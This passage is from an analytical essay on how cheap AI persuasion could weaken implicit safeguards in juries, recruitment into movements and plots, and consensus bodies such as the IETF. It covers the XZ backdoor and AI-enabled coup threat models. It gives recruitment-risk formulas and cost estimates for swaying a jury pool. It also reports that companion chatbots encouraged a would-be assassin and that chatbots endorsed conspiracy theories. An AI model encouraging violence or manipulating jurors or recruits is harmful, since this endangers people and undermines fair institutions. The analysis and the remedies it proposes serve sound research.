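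Jurors also influence one another after the first ballot, which matters even more. The conviction rates in the table above make it possible to estimate how much. If jurors make up their minds independently before they start talking, the probability of each starting split follows from the chance of winning each juror. Multiplying these probabilities by the conviction rates gives:

| Chance of winning each juror | All 12 on the first ballot | Conviction after deliberation |
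|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 39% |
| 80% | 7% | 58% |
| 90% | 28% | 81% |
| 99% | 89% | 97% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some of the conviction rates rest on fewer than 20 juries and mock juries fail to agree much more often than real ones. But it suggests that requiring unanimity protects defendants less than the simple calculation implies, because majorities persuade dissenters. It also suggests that making persuasion easier would change verdicts less than that calculation implies. Raising the chance of winning each juror from 90 to 99 percent triples the share of juries that agree at once but raises the conviction rate only from 81 to 97 percent.

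Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people. Under this rule, one juror's vote decides the outcome only when the other 11 have voted to convict. Suppose that half of defendants are guilty, each juror independently gets the right impression 80 percent of the time, and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90 percent sure. A juror who leans toward acquittal may reason that if the 11 others all saw signs of guilt, the odds of guilt are about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict. But if everyone reasons this way, a guilty vote no longer shows that the juror saw any sign of guilt.

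With these numbers, jurors who lean toward acquittal vote to convict 58 percent of the time in the model's equilibrium. The jury then convicts 0.7 percent of innocent defendants and fails to convict 65 percent of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, jurors would vote as they saw the case, and the two error rates would be 0.4 percent and 2 percent.

In the model, jurors vote once, without talking, and anything short of 12 guilty votes is an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials, which often give jurors a reason to vote honestly again and make unanimity look much better. Feddersen, however, said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

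Persuasion can make agreement among jurors misleading. A doubtful juror can reasonably treat the agreement of the other 11 as evidence if they reached their views separately. But if one brilliant speech swayed all 11, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than a single opinion, and the doubtful juror may still defer to it.

### One side, both sides and outside the courtroom

An AI can't address a jury, so a lawyer would have to deliver its arguments, which removes much of its advantage. In the British experiments described earlier, AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A lawyer's closing speech also has to be brief, and the rules of evidence exclude many of the claims an AI might make in a chat.

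AI might be more useful before the trial. It could help a lawyer choose which facts to present together, the search problem Wojtowicz described, or play the jurors in hundreds of rehearsals. But rehearsals only help if the simulated jurors react like real ones, and even human mock juries seem to treat close cases differently from real juries.

If only the richer side had these advantages, the harm could be serious. If a prosecutor's chance of winning each juror rose from 80 to 90 percent while the evidence and the defence stayed the same, convictions would rise from 58 to 81 percent by the estimate above. An injured worker suing a large company could be put at a similar disadvantage. But when excellent persuasion costs almost nothing, one side can keep an advantage only if it has something else, such as private data about the jurors or a court rule that stops the other side from using the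 same methods.

If both sides had access to skilled persuasion, differences in lawyers' speaking skills would matter less. Verdicts might then depend more on the evidence, although opposing persuaders don't always cancel each other out. Defendants could gain slightly more than prosecutors, because a defence lawyer needs to find only one convincing doubt, and a hung jury is usually better for the defendant than a conviction.

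Persuasion outside the courtroom is a greater threat to the rules because the other side can't hear it or reply. For example, a defendant might win over one in ten of the county's potential jurors before the trial, in a case where everyone else would vote to convict. If jury selection removed none of them, the defendant's chance of avoiding conviction would rise from about 2 percent to 19 percent.

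This would be difficult because it would take so many conversations. In a county with 500,000 potential jurors, the defendant would need to persuade 50,000. If half of all conversations succeeded, that would take 100,000 conversations, or $368,000 at Chen and colleagues' price of $3.68 each. A wealthy defendant could afford that, but might not find enough people in one county willing to talk. Most of the effect would probably also fade before a trial several months away.

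After jury selection, a persuader would need to reach only 12 people. Contacting them secretly is a crime, but jurors could seek out an AI themselves. A juror who asks a chatbot what "reckless" means breaks the rule against outside research, and neither lawyer can correct the answer. The other jurors might not correct it either. *A Jury of One* says one benefit of deliberation is that jurors correct one another's errors, but Devine and colleagues found that jurors often miss mistaken statements about the law and rarely correct them.

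### The AI video in Arizona

The best-known use of AI to influence an American court involved a judge, not a jury. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI version of her brother said it was a recreation and told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. The defence did not object, and Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI," according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years in prison.

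On 30 September 2026, a state appeals court upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out the sentence. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court found the video unreliable and found that Lang had relied on it. Horcasitas will have a new sentencing hearing, according to *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026).

Everyone in the courtroom knew that a computer had made the video, so it was not quite false participation. But it gave words written after Pelkey's death the emotional force of his own face and voice. An experienced judge gave weight to it, so a jury might have too.

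The explicit rules eventually worked, though it took 17 months. They might not have worked if jurors had seen the video. The appeals court had a record of what the judge said about it, but jurors deliberate in secret and don't give reasons. A court therefore has to rule on whether to allow such material before jurors see it.

### Repairs

Given the Arizona case, the simplest remedy would be for courts to require each side to disclose AI-made exhibits before a hearing, so that the other side has time to object. This would deal with fabricated voices and faces, but not with a persuasive speech that a lawyer delivers in person.

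Judges could also give more guidance on how to deliberate. Devine and colleagues suggest telling jurors to discuss all the evidence before voting and to use secret ballots, which make it harder for a majority to pressure the rest. In one experiment, evenly split six-person juries acquitted 75 percent of the time when the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, and 61 percent of the time when those who favoured conviction did. A secret ballot would remove that effect, but it would help less against a speech that had already convinced everyone.

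Courts need stronger measures against pretrial publicity. Devine and colleagues conclude that questioning potential jurors and telling them to ignore what they have read are both rather ineffective. They recommend that judges consider moving the trial, postponing it or ordering the participants not to speak publicly. Postponement may work especially well against AI conversations, because their effects fade. It can't protect jurors from closing arguments, because a court could hardly delay their vote by six months.

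Courts could help keep jurors away from chatbots by making it easier to get help from the judge. Jurors generally find legal instructions hard to understand, so they have less reason to ask a chatbot if they have plain written definitions and can send questions to the judge.

### Defendants with poor lawyers

Cheap persuasion could also make trials fairer. Clark reports that Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it might help public defenders and people who represent themselves compete with better-funded opponents. Courts could help by giving every defence lawyer access to the rehearsal tools that wealthy clients use.

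The Philadelphia results suggest the gain would be limited. The appointed lawyers' main problem was too little preparation, and a better speech can't make up for failing to interview a witness. Real AI systems can also read case files and look for gaps in the evidence, which might help these defendants more than persuasion would.

Guilty pleas are a greater worry, because a defendant who pleads guilty never reaches the jury and loses the protection of its rules. Public defenders in Philadelphia seem to have helped their clients by persuading more of them to accept a deal. But a lawyer with too many cases could use equally good arguments to talk an innocent client into pleading guilty. When the judge asks whether the plea is voluntary, the client will truthfully say yes, having been persuaded. Defendants would be better protected if they had a week or two to withdraw a plea, and a free meeting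 with a second lawyer who gains nothing from a quick settlement.

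## Recruitment into movements, armed groups and conspiracies

Anyone who wants to start a union, raise an army or overthrow a government has to recruit people first. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

The need to recruit is an implicit safeguard, because large or dangerous projects need many willing people and most people say no. A plotter also risks exposure with every approach, since anyone who refuses may go to the police.

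Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials, which would let a small group seize power without many people's help. In a scenario where persuasion becomes easier but machines can't replace anyone, the plotters still need people, so the safeguard depends on how hard those people are to persuade.

### How often people say yes

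In the 1970s, many parents and journalists believed that the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies, brainwashed young people at residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this by following people who attended. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 workshop participants and 1,621 workshop applicants. She reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about nine in ten workshop participants did not join, and that most of those who joined left within two years.

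These people had agreed to spend days listening, so the church had already done the work of getting their attention. A persuasion rate of around 10 percent is high compared with advertising but far below what people feared.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints reported about 308,000 converts in 2024 and about 74,000 full-time missionaries, or roughly four converts per missionary. If a missionary works 50 hours a week, that is more than 600 hours of work per convert. Some converts would have joined anyway through friends or relatives, so the missionaries' effect is probably smaller than this ratio suggests.

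In the 2000s and 2010s, the US Army typically spent well over $1 billion a year on recruiters, advertising and bonuses to enlist some 60,000 to 80,000 active-duty soldiers, or around $20,000 each. Some of that money bought persuasion, but the bonuses paid people to enlist, and better arguments might reduce the need for them.

### The danger of asking

A church loses only time when someone refuses, whereas a conspirator may lose everything. Suppose a share s of the people approached agree to join, a share q of those who refuse report the approach, and the plot needs n people. If people decide independently, the chance of recruiting all of them before anyone reports it is:

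**chance of success = [s / (s + (1 − s) × q)]ⁿ**

People who refuse and keep quiet drop out of the formula, because the plotter can simply ask somebody else. If 5 percent of those who refuse report it, the chances are:

| Share who agree | 10 people needed | 50 people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 40% | 49% | 3% |
| 80% | 88% | 54% |

Better persuasion therefore helps a conspirator by reducing both the number of approaches needed and the number of people left to report them. For a plot of ten people, a rise in s from 5 to 40 percent raises the chance of success from almost nothing to about even. A plot that needs 50 people would still probably fail. The danger is greater if AI also reduces the number of people needed, as Davidson and his co-authors expect, because a plot that shrinks from 50 people to 10 has the odds in the left-hand column instead of the right-hand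 one.

Real plotters do better than the 5 percent row shows, because they start with people they know, who are more likely to agree and less likely to inform. But the formula leaves out recruits who join and later talk.

### Recruits who might be informers

*The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) argues that a terrorist recruiter's main problem is trust. Hegghammer studied al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia from 2002 to 2006. His sources were the group's magazines, films and biographies of dead members, and press interviews with captured ones. The group published a great deal online, yet Hegghammer found no account of anyone it had recruited online. The group's leaders apologised to people who offered to join over the internet and told them to form their own cells.

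An informer can praise the cause as warmly as a believer can, so praise is poor evidence of loyalty. The group preferred people whose history would be hard to fake, or people a trusted veteran would vouch for. At least 38 of its 69 best-known members had already fought abroad.

A group can reduce its risk of infiltration by demanding a sign that is hard for informers to fake. Suppose one applicant in ten is an informer. A group of 50 that accepts everyone then has less than a 1 percent chance of containing no informers. If the group instead demands a sign that half of the genuine applicants can give but only 1 percent of informers can fake, informers make up about 1 in 450 of those who pass, and the chance that a group of 50 contains none rises to about 90 percent. However, the group also turns away half of its genuine supporters.

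Making persuasion easier with AI does little to solve this problem and may make it worse. An informer could use the same AI to prepare a convincing story. Hegghammer also remarks that a recruit who needs a lot of persuasion is "by definition untrustworthy" to a terrorist group. Someone whom a chatbot talked into joining last week might be talked out of it next week, possibly by the police. Like an election official with a box of signatures, an armed group that recruited this way could not tell lasting commitment from the effect of a good conversation.

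This is a study of one group under heavy police pressure, and much of the evidence comes from the group's own propaganda. Rebels who control territory have less to fear from informers and can be less selective. Vetting also doesn't stop people who act alone. Hegghammer mentions one man who carried out an attack by himself because he was frustrated at failing to find collaborators.

### What friends add

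In 1964, the Freedom Summer project invited volunteers, most of them northern students, to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and three activists were murdered that June. McAdam (1986), in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but did not go.

All 961 had believed in the project enough to apply, but a quarter didn't go. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam argued that strong belief makes people inclined to take part in risky activism, while experience and friends help them act on that inclination. The petition experiments showed a related gap between changing views and prompting action, but the stakes in Mississippi were much higher.

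The comparison can't establish that friendship caused people to go, because the most committed students may have made more activist friends to begin with. Still, it suggests that even if a recruiter had perfect arguments, many people would agree and then stay at home. A chatbot might offer company too, but it can't sit beside a volunteer on the bus to Mississippi or be there when the volunteer is arrested.

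### When one person's decision changes everyone's

People also consider how many others have joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person expects to gain and lose, including the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows.

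Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

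The general rule is:

**r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]**

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) equals r.

In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, a persuader could start a full riot by lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1, while lowering another's from 99 to 50 would achieve nothing. A persuader who must pay for each conversation would have to know whom to talk to, but one who can talk to everybody for almost nothing would not. Lowering thresholds can never make the crowd smaller in this model, so an opponent who wants to stop a riot has to raise one, for example by convincing the second person to wait.

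Small changes in many people's thresholds can matter as much as a change in one person's. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the rule above implies that only about 4 percent of a very large crowd will act. If a persuader lowers everyone's threshold by half a percentage point, nearly everyone will act. An observer would probably conclude that the second crowd was far angrier, although the two crowds' thresholds barely differed.

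Real crowds are probably less sensitive to one person's absence. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes act slightly too early or too late. In one version, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 percent chance of joining at the next step, so the missing person in Granovetter's example would seldom hold up the crowd for long. They found that a little randomness made outcomes easier to predict from how much people wanted to act, and that it could start movements that had too few instigators. If they are right, persuading one crucial person matters less than Granovetter's example suggests, and changing how much the whole crowd wants to act matters more.

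The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they want. Under a repressive government, many citizens who would welcome a revolution praise the regime in public for fear of punishment, and each sees only the others' praise. A small event can then lead a few people to speak openly, which encourages others, and a government that looked popular can fall within weeks. Kuran used this to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of communism surprised almost everyone.

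People in a society like this may need little persuasion, since they already agree and lack only the knowledge that others do. A chatbot could tell each citizen that the neighbours are ready to march, but citizens would have reason to doubt it, especially if the secret police could run the same chatbot. Unlike the radio broadcasts in Rwanda, a private conversation can't show people what their neighbours have heard. Chatbots may therefore be better at building hidden agreement than at bringing it into the open.

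### Chatbots and radicalisation

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen, according to BBC News (2023). He had spent much of that month talking to an AI "girlfriend" whose messages encouraged him. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody.

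The chatbot seems to have strengthened a plan Chail already had; it did not recruit him for anybody. He was mentally ill, and prosecutors said he had earlier applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Allen (2025) considers this kind of case a likelier near-term danger than a chatbot that extremists build to win converts. By December 2025, Allen had found only one other possible case of chatbot radicalisation with a political overtone, in which a 17-year-old in France said ChatGPT had contributed to the radicalisation.

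Jonathan Hall, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined seven ways generative AI might contribute to terrorism. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult of them. But he said that without more evidence of generative AI being used this way in practice, the threat was "purely theoretical", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* (2025).

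Cases involving AI have since become more common. In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. According to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, lists more than 30 public cases of AI use in violence, with more than 70 deaths.

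These counts mostly cover people who used AI to prepare for violence. Helping someone prepare is a different ability from persuasion, and the easy-persuasion scenario excludes it. The counts are little help in estimating how many of the attackers would have remained peaceful without a chatbot. Counting only attacks would also miss people whom a chatbot made more extreme but who never became violent.

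*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) gives some idea of how often chatbots encourage extremism. The study collected about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to prompts involving antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. One chatbot, Gab's Arya, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Mainstream chatbots often challenged the user or redirected the conversation, but about 1 in 30 of their responses was high-risk. Their average risk, on a scale from one to five, rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, did worse than general-purpose ones.

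The most common fault in the higher-risk responses was agreeing with a conspiracy theory. Dukić and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so they measured how chatbots would respond to an extremist, not whether the replies changed anyone. The results also describe chatbots that go along with their users, whereas a recruiter's chatbot would be given its own aim and would argue with people who disagreed, as the chatbots in the political experiments did. The difference between Arya and the other chatbots suggests that the owner's choices would matter a great deal.

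### Paid saboteurs

European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of hiring people online for arson and other sabotage. Lithuanian prosecutors said a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024 after his handlers promised him €10,000 and a BMW. In Britain, Dylan Earl organised an arson attack for Russia's Wagner Group on a London warehouse linked to Ukraine. He and an accomplice found other men to set the fire for money, and a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison in 2025.

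These cases are evidence that a foreign state can find recruits without meeting them, but they don't involve much persuasion in the sense used here, which excludes payment. The recruits didn't need to share Russia's aims, and some people hired for such jobs may not know who is paying them. Better arguments would make little difference to someone who only wants €10,000. They could matter more if they convinced people to do the same jobs unpaid, because investigators would then have no payments to trace.

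Weinstein (2005), in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, argues that rebel groups with plenty of money to pay recruits attract opportunists who care little about the group's long-term goals. Hanson (2020), in *Good Times and Bad Apples*, similarly argues that a truce makes life as a rebel safer and easier, so more people want to join, but the newcomers are less committed. In both cases, hardship screens recruits for the group, much as the cost of collecting signatures screens petitions for the state.

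### Lawful movements and members who stay

Lawful movements would gain more than conspiracies would if persuasion took less time and effort. A tenants' association can approach every flat in a building openly, and it loses only a few minutes when someone refuses. It doesn't need to fear informers, and it can accept a member who has doubts. Many worthwhile groups never start because the two or three people who care don't have time to talk to everyone else. An AI could hold those conversations for them.

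Keeping recruits is harder than gaining them. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people at a workshop like those Barker studied join, and 45 are still members two years later. Suppose also that near-best persuasion would get 500 to join. If the extra 400 leave as quickly as opinions faded in the British experiments, only about a seventh of them, or 57, will stay. The group would gain five times as many recruits but only a little over twice as many lasting members, and it would have spent time training nearly 400 people who left.

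That estimate could be too pessimistic, because membership itself changes people. A new member makes friends, takes on duties and hears the group's case every week, whereas the people in the experiments had only one conversation. According to Kirkus Reviews, McAdam argues in his later book on Freedom Summer that the summer radicalised the volunteers and laid the foundations of a national network of activists. If joining has effects like these, persuading someone to join for a single month could be enough. No experiment has yet tested whether people stay in a group as long when an AI persuades them to join as when a friend does.

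People who join a group only briefly can still do harm if their numbers matter as soon as they join. A political party that lets new members vote for its leader is vulnerable to anyone who can recruit many people for even a few weeks.

### Repairs

#### Probation

An organisation can make new members wait before they vote or hold office. In 2015 Britain's Labour Party let anyone who paid £3 and declared support for the party vote for its leader, and Jeremy Corbyn won easily. For the next contest, in 2016, the party barred members who had joined in the previous six months from voting and raised the supporters' fee to £25. More than 180,000 people applied to vote as supporters at the higher fee, and Corbyn won again with a larger share of the vote.

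Neither barrier did much to stop supporters who really wanted to take part, nor should it have. A waiting period works better against people whose enthusiasm fades, so it suits the threat from persuasive conversations. A year would exclude more of these people than six months, but would also leave sincere newcomers without a say for longer. An organisation could let newcomers attend meetings and speak from the first day, and delay only their vote.

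#### Sponsorship

A group can require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer. This slows a sudden influx. If each member of a 100-person society may sponsor two newcomers a year, the society can grow to at most 300 in the first year. Sponsorship also gives the newcomer a personal tie, which may help them stay. But a member can honestly vouch for a friend whom an AI persuaded the day before, so the sponsor should have known the newcomer for some time. Sponsorship also keeps out people who don't know any members, which is a serious fault in a union or a party, since these should be open to strangers.

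#### Detecting mass approaches

When persuasion takes little effort, a recruiter may be tempted to approach far more people, which makes the recruiter easier to notice. If a violent group contacts 100,000 people and only one in 10,000 tells the police, the police can expect ten reports, and they need only a few to start looking for the source. Companies that run chatbots and messaging services can also look for accounts that approach thousands of strangers in the same way.

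Investigators would have to consider what a recruiter asks people to do, not just how many people the recruiter contacts, because charities, churches and unions also contact thousands of strangers. This wouldn't help when a lonely user starts the conversation with a chatbot. Varga (2026) warns in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that officials have learned to watch the channels extremists use, which may no longer be enough when someone becomes radical in conversation with a chatbot.

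Companies can see conversations on their own chatbots, but they have to decide when to tell the police. Novinky.cz reports that OpenAI blocked Jesse Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died, but did not alert the police at the time. Reporting every suspicious user, however, could give the police far more false alarms than real threats. If ten in a million users were planning violence, and a monitoring system caught nine of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, the police would receive about 1,000 innocent names along with the nine real ones. A company could have trained staff review the flagged conversations first, and offer help to users who seem desperate but not dangerous. Company monitoring would not cover someone who runs an openly available model on a private computer.

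## Consensus-building in legislatures, standards bodies and online communities

A group that needs broad agreement has to deal with people who refuse, whereas a recruiter can ask someone else. Under the US Constitution, for example, the Senate can approve a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. If all 100 attend, any 34 can block it, so the president has to convince some of the opponents or offer them something, such as a change to the text.

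The US Senate's two-thirds requirement for approving treaties protects a minority only as long as its members are hard to persuade. If a good conversation could persuade most opponents, the president could get 67 votes without changing the treaty.

### How large a majority to require

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) analysed how someone would choose a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will decide. This person expects two kinds of cost.

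External costs are the harm a member of a group suffers from the others' decisions. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town where any resident could order street repairs at public expense. Residents would get the full benefit of repairs to their own street but pay only part of the bill, so the town would repair too many streets. The more residents who have to agree, the less often this happens. If everyone has to agree, external costs fall to zero, because any member can veto a harmful decision.

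Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who have to agree. The rise is slow at first, because if one member asks too much in return for agreeing, the others can turn to someone else. When nearly everyone must agree, nobody can be replaced, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision costs mattered.

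The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Nothing in the model favours a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want larger majorities for decisions that could take away their property, citing towns that require near-consensus among neighbouring owners to change how someone may use a piece of land.

An invented example shows what cheaper persuasion does to this choice. Let k be the share of members who have to agree, and let B measure how hard agreement is to reach:

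**external cost = 100 × (1 − k)**

**decision cost = B × k / (1 − k)**

| Situation | Best required share | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive persuasion (B = 25) | 50% | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Cheap persuasion (B = 4) | 80% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Cheap persuasion, but only a quarter of consents reflect members' interests | 60% | 85 | 6 | 91 |

When persuasion becomes easier, raising the share of members who must agree adds less to the effort of reaching a decision, so the group can seek agreement from more of the people whom a decision might hurt. The best required share rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the total of effort and harm falls by half.

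The last row drops the assumption that people agree only to what is good for them. If a skilled persuader has talked three-quarters of the consenting members into something against their interests, the external cost becomes 100 × (1 − 0.25k), which never falls below 75, even at unanimity. Requiring more people to agree adds little protection, so the best share to require drops to 60 percent, and the group is worse off than when persuasion was harder. With these numbers, easier persuasion helps the group only if at least about half of the consents reflect members' interests.

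The example probably exaggerates how much persuasion can do near unanimity, where much of the difficulty comes from bargaining. A landowner who demands double the market price understands the plan, and a better explanation of its merits may not lower the price. The model also assumes that people choose a rule without knowing which side they will be on. Someone who expects to have the only good persuader would want a different rule from someone who expects to be that persuader's target.

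### Why a ruler might want a divided public

In a fuller version of Kunievsky's model of a ruler who pays to win majority support, the ruler plans ahead. In each period a random event determines which of two policies the ruler wants, and the ruler can enact either one if the public is split exactly evenly. Shifting opinion costs the same in either direction, opinion then stays where the ruler leaves it, and nobody else tries to persuade the public.

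A ruler who stays in power gains from an evenly divided public. Suppose that getting the right policy is worth 1 and that moving support by a share x costs 25x². If 80 percent of people favour the first policy and the ruler comes to want the second, winning over the 30 percent it needs would cost 25 × 0.3², or 2.25, which is more than the policy is worth. If opinion is evenly split, the ruler can have either policy at no cost. Kunievsky proves that such a ruler never moves opinion away from an even split, and calls the drift toward it a "polarization pull".

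Kunievsky also argues that the drift speeds up as persuasion gets cheaper. The proof is incomplete, because it treats the value of a divided public as fixed. Cheaper persuasion in the future makes a divided public less valuable today, since the ruler could change people's minds cheaply later. In the two-period version, with costs of the form kx², a lower k makes the ruler intervene in more situations, but it does not lead to larger steps in situations where the ruler would have intervened anyway. In Kunievsky's simulations, the ruler also intervened over a wider range of opinion, so the conclusion may well hold for costs of this form.

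When two parties take turns in power and always want opposite policies, an even split in public opinion helps whoever governs next. The party in power may therefore prefer a majority so large that reversing it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". If persuasion costs 100x², a 60 percent majority is large enough. At 25x² the majority must be 70 percent, and at 4x² it must be 100 percent. At still lower costs, no majority is large enough to deter the rival. This explains why, in the simulations, high-cost persuasion can leave the public fairly united while low-cost persuasion pulls opinion back toward an even split.

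The even split depends on the voting rule. If a policy needed two-thirds support to pass, the most convenient level of support for the ruler would be two-thirds, and the public would be less divided. The result also depends on opinions lasting once the ruler has shifted them. If they faded as they did in the British experiments, a ruler would have to keep persuading people to maintain a division that might never be useful. A ruler who knows which policy it will want also has little reason to divide the public.

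In this model, "polarization" also means only that opinion is evenly split. A public split equally over cycle lanes counts as fully polarised, even if nobody feels strongly about them.

### Weighing objections instead of counting votes

Some groups try to decide without a voting threshold. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership, so it can't say who would be entitled to vote. It relies on "rough consensus" instead. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a working group's chair should look for objections the group has not answered. Participants sometimes hum for or against an idea, which gives the chair a sense of their views without looking like a vote.

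In Resnick's first example, 100 people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In his second, an engineer loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair can then declare rough consensus against them, even if only five people actively support the original choice.

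Recruiting a crowd therefore achieves little. The millions of fake comments on net neutrality would have counted as a handful of objections. Similarly, the volunteer editor who closes a dispute on Wikipedia is supposed to judge the arguments by the site's policies rather than count votes. Neither system always works this way. Resnick wrote partly to complain that IETF groups were drifting toward majority voting.

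But weighing arguments has its own implicit safeguard, which is that good arguments take knowledge and time to produce. The engineer's colleagues failed because they had nothing to say. With a persuasive AI, each could have sent a different, well-written reply, and the chair would have had to check whether the group had already answered it. If an AI can write a plausible objection in one minute and volunteers need two hours to deal with it, 30 objections take half an hour to write and 60 hours to answer. Resnick also thinks a group has to address a substantive objection even if the person who raised it has disappeared. That is sensible when the objection identifies a real flaw, but it lets someone outside the group create a lot of work and then leave.

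People may stop arguing because they run out of energy. Resnick insists that giving up is not the same as agreeing, and that the chair should still look for an answer to the objection. In practice, an engineer may fall silent from tiredness or because they were convinced, and the chair has to guess why. English Wikipedia now lets editors collapse discussion comments that an AI obviously wrote, but this doesn't help when a person has rewritten the AI's argument or sincerely adopted it.

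| Decision rule | Who has to agree in a group of 100 | What cheap persuasion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 members | Makes it easier to outvote the rest |
| Two-thirds majority | 67 members | Lets a proposer win over the blocking minority without concessions |
| Unanimity | All 100 | Leaves one determined holdout able to block |
| Rough consensus | No fixed number, but the chair has to find that the group has answered the objections | Adds little by recruiting supporters, but can exhaust opponents or sway the chair |
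| One person in charge | That person | Lets a persuader concentrate on a single target |

A chair who can overrule 100 people is also an attractive target for persuaders. IETF participants can appeal against the chair's decision, so a persuader may have to convince several experienced people, but many online projects have no appeal process.

### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. For years it depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements.

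Other accounts then began to complain. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, "Jigar Kumar" wrote in April 2022 that one of Tan's changes was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related project. Collin apologised the same day, said his resources were "too limited" and suggested that Tan might have a bigger role in future. The Intercept (2024) reported that some of the complainers urged Collin to hand over the project or add another maintainer, and that he made Tan a co-maintainer. The accounts seemed to come from nowhere, and they disappeared afterwards.

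In March 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in new versions of XZ that could have given an attacker access to a great many computers. Most of those computers had not yet installed the new versions.

The complainers were probably invented, which would make their messages false participation. But the messages still influenced Collin, as did Tan's patience and helpfulness. Collin had no reason to doubt that users were unhappy, and he needed the help. He was an overworked volunteer who could decide without a vote or formal consensus, even though many systems relied on his decision.

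The complaints had taken almost no effort to write. Most of the effort went into Tan's two years of competent programming, which persuasion alone can't replace. In the cheap-persuasion scenario, an attacker could put friendly pressure on thousands of maintainers at once but would still need programmers to earn the maintainers' trust. Real AI systems can also write software, so the scenario understates the danger to projects like XZ.

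Other attackers may have tried the same approach. Openwall (2024) reproduces an April 2024 warning about suspicious emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects. The emails, sent under different names but with similar messages, asked the foundation to appoint a new maintainer who had done little work on the project. Because the request went to a foundation, persuading one tired person would not have been enough.

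### An AI that looks for common ground

The patience that can wear down an opponent can also help a group agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that agreement can emerge when people reason together under fair conditions. It works in four steps:

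1. About five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts 16 statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to choose a winner. It repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves.
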